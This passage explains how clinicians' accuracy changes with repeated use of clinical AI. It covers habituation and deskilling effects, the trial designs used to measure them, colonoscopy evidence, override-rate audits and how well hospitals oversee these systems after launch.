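Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these changes. The definitions depend on whether clinicians have used the system before and whether they have it now. Suppose radiologists reading X-rays six months after the launch of fracture software have these accuracies:

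| | Software off now | Software on now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it before | 80% | 86% |
| Used it on every case until now | 77% | 82% |

If *A*(new, on) is the accuracy of radiologists who have the software for the first time, and the other three cells follow the same pattern, the effects are:

immediate effect = *A*(new, on) − *A*(new, off) = 86 − 80 = +6 points

habituation effect = *A*(used, on) − *A*(new, on) = 82 − 86 = −4 points

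global effect = *A*(used, on) − *A*(new, off) = 82 − 80 = +2 points

skilling effect = *A*(used, off) − *A*(new, off) = 77 − 80 = −3 points

The immediate effect is what the software does for someone who has just received it. The habituation effect is what repeated use adds or takes away. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between having the software on every case and never having had it, because *A*(new, on) cancels out: 6 − 4 = 2. The skilling effect is separate from this sum and is how much better or worse people work without the software because they used to have it.

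A hospital that measured only the global effect would know that the software adds two points, but not that two-thirds of the initial benefit had disappeared. When the benefit fades like this, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training or showing the output only for cases where it is most likely to help. If the software did harm at first and helped later, they suggest having staff practise with it before using it on real patients.

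A negative habituation effect can mean either that staff have come to trust the software too much or that they have come to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. The catch rate and the wrongful override rate give more direct evidence, because over-reliance lowers the catch rate, while staff who distrust good advice override more correct outputs.

The two rates also matter when accuracy improves. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases. At launch, reviewers catch 70% of its errors and wrongly override 2% of its right outputs, which leaves 34 errors per 1,000 cases. A year later, they catch only 50% but wrongly override only 0.5%, which leaves about 30. Habituation has slightly improved accuracy, but reviewers now miss 25 of the system's 50 errors instead of 15, which makes care less safe if the missed errors are the dangerous ones.

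The benefit of a system can also shrink for reasons unrelated to repeated use. Suppose the benefit falls from six points in the first month to two in the sixth. If radiologists who first get the software in month six still gain six points, habituation explains the whole fall. If they gain only three, habituation explains one of the four lost points, and something else, such as a change in the patients, explains the other three.

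### Staggering the starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs clinicians in every cell of the table at the same time. A standard stepped wedge trial introduces a treatment to groups at different, randomly chosen times. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" also withdraws it from other groups at different times. It adds one group that always has the system and one that never does.

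For a five-month trial with 20 clinicians, the simplest version would have ten pairs. One pair always has the software and one never does. In each of months two to five, another pair starts using it and a different pair stops. In month four, the pair who have just started show the effect of first use, and the pair who have just stopped show how people work without the software after getting used to it. Four clinicians have had the software throughout, and four have not had it yet. The other eight started or stopped in an earlier month, so they contribute nothing to month four's estimates.

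The double wedge gives less precise estimates than a plain trial. A plain trial that gave the software to ten of 20 clinicians would use all 20 to estimate the global effect every month. The double wedge uses eight of them in month four and only four in month five. Two clinicians who judge 100 cases each also give a very rough figure, with a margin of at least five points either side. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that make better use of the available clinicians, but these cannot remove the loss of precision.

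A hospital that mainly wants to know how things stand after six months could use only four groups. One would have the software throughout, one would never have it, one would start using it for the last two weeks, and one would stop using it then. With ten clinicians per group, each handling 100 cases in those two weeks, the trial might detect the six-point gain but would probably miss the three-point loss of skill. Several hospitals would have to pool their results to measure an effect that small.

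The design also assumes that clinicians do not influence one another and that the software stays the same. Pharmacists who share an office will hear about each other's experiences, and a vendor may update the model during the study. Assigning whole sites to each schedule keeps colleagues from influencing each other's results but requires many more sites.

### Why randomising case by case misleads

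A simpler approach is to decide at random, for each case, whether to show the AI's output. Every clinician then works both with and without the system, so differences between clinicians largely cancel out. But the hospital wants to compare clinicians who don't use the system with clinicians who always have it, and this trial includes neither group because everyone has the system for only some cases.

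Wang and Baiocchi modelled three ways in which behaviour could change: growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue, and improving judgement about when to trust the system. In all three, the trial's long-run error depends on the habituation effect and on *p*, the share of cases with AI:

error in the estimated global effect = −(1 − *p*) × habituation effect

With AI on half the cases and a habituation effect of −4 points, the trial overstates the benefit by two points, measuring four instead of two. Their models assume no loss of skill, but any such loss would make the error larger. If half the exposure caused half of the three-point loss, clinicians would be right in 84% of cases with AI and 78.5% without it. The trial would then show a benefit of 5.5 points, nearly three times the real one, partly because using the system had made clinicians less accurate without it.

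Case-by-case randomisation can still be the better choice for a small trial that only needs a rough estimate of the global effect. In simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge needed at least 175 clinicians to get closer to the true effect on average than case-by-case randomisation when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. But case-by-case randomisation offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

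Few researchers have looked for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 trials (19%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it, although every trial included people who used it more than once. The count is approximate because an AI tool searched and screened the papers, and one person checked the data it extracted. The median trial had only 28 decisions per participant, so most were too short to show what months of use would do.

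### Whether endoscopists lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, these centres introduced software for spotting adenomas, which they then used on some days and not on others as part of a randomised trial.

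Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the AI software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each endoscopist had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

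This observational before-and-after study had no group of endoscopists who never received the software, so the drop equals the skilling effect only if nothing else changed. *Augmentation or erosion* treats the drop as an early signal, because time trends, the season or a different mix of patients could have contributed. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, which could have lowered detection because adenomas are much more common in older people. More of them were men, which should have raised detection. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

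The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). But two age bands are a crude adjustment for a condition that depends so strongly on age.

Forgetting would also be a surprising explanation for such a quick change. The study included 734 examinations with AI, about 39 per endoscopist, though the endoscopists probably used it in others too. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may have inspected the bowel less carefully because they were used to software pointing things out. Budzyń and Romańczyk describe the result as a change in behaviour, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

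The harm to patients is also uncertain. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after the software arrived (0.063 per examination) as before (0.062). They may have missed mainly smaller growths.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

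| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that this group did about as well after the AI period as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval includes a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

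Both studies could be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, where much of the Polish drop may have occurred. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, and improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither study had a group that never used AI.

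The evidence justifies measuring how well hospital clinicians work without AI, but not assuming that this skill declines. If the Polish drop is real, it also affects trials in which the same endoscopists alternate between days with and without AI, because poorer work on the days without AI would make the software look better than it is.

### Keeping up unaided practice

Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good, to keep the skill. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues propose that clinicians similarly do a minimum number of cases without AI, with their results serving as a baseline for detecting a decline. Hospitals could also switch the AI off without warning to see whether staff can work safely without it. Few clinicians outside surgery have their performance measured regularly after their final exams, though Britain's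 diabetic eye screening programme does this for the people who grade its images.

The hospital needs to measure unaided performance before launch, because it cannot recover that baseline afterwards. It also needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. If ten pharmacists each write 20 lists a month by hand and get 15 in 1,000 wrong, one month's lists will contain about three errors, and even a doubling could be chance. Over a year, they will write 2,400 lists with about 36 errors, and a rise to 72 would be hard to attribute to chance. An independent pharmacist has to check the lists, because the pharmacists who wrote them cannot count errors they didn't notice.

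Practising without AI can disadvantage patients if the AI improves care. In the fracture example, radiologists who were used to the software were right 82% of the time with it and 77% without it, so the risk of error is five percentage points higher each time they practise on a real patient. They could practise on old X-rays instead, or give their own answer on a live case before they see the output. Answering first protects the patient but may underestimate unaided skill, because people tend to look less carefully when they know they will see the computer's marks afterwards.

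A loss of unaided skill matters more when staff often have to work without the software. If the fracture software is unavailable 1% of the time, a three-point loss in unaided accuracy lowers average accuracy by only 0.03 points, far less than the two points the software adds. The habituation effect already includes any harm that lost skill does while the software is running, for instance because radiologists miss more of its errors. The skilling effect matters more if the hospital has to suspend the system for weeks.

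Trainees are a harder problem because they may never acquire the skill. Ong and colleagues call this "never skilling" and suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. A before-and-after study cannot detect this, because these trainees have no earlier unaided performance to compare with. The hospital would have to compare them with trainees who learned without AI, and such trainees may soon be hard to find.

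### What an override rate can show

Software logs often record how frequently reviewers change the output, which makes the override rate the cheapest measure of reliance after launch. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that reviewers accept whatever it produces. If reviewers change every error they notice, the rate combines all three quantities that a safety team wants to know:

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

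Here *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Many combinations give the same total, so the hospital needs an audit to separate them. Suppose pharmacists on two wards override 2% of 5,000 drafts, and independent experts then check all the overridden drafts and 1,000 of the accepted ones:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden | 100 | 100 |
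| Overrides that corrected an error | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts among the 1,000 accepted ones checked | 5 | 40 |
| Estimated errors missed in all 4,900 accepted drafts | about 25 | 196 |
| Estimated catch rate | 77% | 29% |

Pharmacists on both wards were right in 80% of their overrides, so an audit of the overrides alone would have shown no difference between the wards. The difference is in the drafts they accepted, which nobody has a reason to look at again. The experts should therefore write the correct list from the chart before they see the draft or learn what the pharmacist decided.

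The audit also has to be large. With 1,000 accepted drafts checked per ward, the plausible range for the catch rate would be 58% to 91% on ward A and 23% to 36% on ward B. With only 200, the two ranges would overlap. Checking 1,000 drafts at four minutes each takes 67 hours, so most hospitals would have to spread the work over several months. They could also check a larger share of drafts for patients on dangerous medicines, as long as they allow for this when calculating the overall rate.

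*Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI that writes consultation notes, suggests a lighter routine in which the clinician writes a brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's, then compares the two. This can expose omissions that ordinary review misses. It is weaker than an independent audit because a clinician who forgot something the patient said will leave it out of both the brief version and the final note.

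Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level, provided the hospital also keeps auditing the system's error rate:

| Override rate | System's error rate | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The system has improved | Whether reviewers still catch the rarer errors |
| Falls | Stays the same | Reviewers check less, or make fewer wrongful overrides | Accepted outputs |
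| Stays the same | Rises | Reviewers miss the additional errors | Accepted outputs, especially new kinds of error |
| Rises | Stays the same | Reviewers catch more errors, or trust the system less | Overridden outputs |

Ong and colleagues recommend tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI as a sign of over-reliance. Agreement alone is ambiguous, because clinicians might have reached the same answer without the AI, but cases where they don't see its output make agreement easier to interpret. Suppose the system runs silently on those cases, and clinicians' answers match its hidden output 88% of the time. If they match 97% of the time when the output is visible, seeing it has changed at least nine decisions in 100. The hospital can then check whether agreement rose mainly when the system was right or also when it was wrong.

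Researchers seldom publish even the rate at which staff override alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found this rate in only four, ranging from 12% to 38%. We cannot tell which of these rates is better without knowing how many alerts were false. If 60% of a system's alerts are false and staff override 38% of all alerts, they accept at least 22 false ones out of every 100 alerts. If only 10% are false, the same override rate means they reject at least 28 correct ones.

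### Whether hospitals keep checking after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that clinician oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

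That conclusion goes well beyond the finding. A study may not mention oversight because none existed, because the study ended soon after launch, or because its purpose was to report the model's accuracy. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check which deployments it covered or what it counted as a formal mechanism. Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if it were random, as many as 22% of such studies could report a mechanism. Some hospitals do monitor their models. A Mayo Clinic team, for example, checked its palliative care model twice a week. The count supports only the narrower claim that published accounts of deployments often do not make clear whether clinicians had a continuing role.

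Other work makes it plausible that the gap is real. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications offering guidance on decision-support systems that learn from data, and found that none suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. There is also little guidance on how to monitor. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 relevant sources, most of them opinion papers or simulations, and only one guideline.

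*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) examined how prepared two AI deployments in the British health service were when they went live or began their pilots. Information governance and procurement were more complete than staff readiness, local validation, and plans for monitoring the systems and stopping them. The researchers scored the deployments afterwards and did not test whether other assessors would have given the same scores. Two deployments cannot represent a whole health service, but they show that a hospital can complete procurement before deciding how to check the people who use the system.
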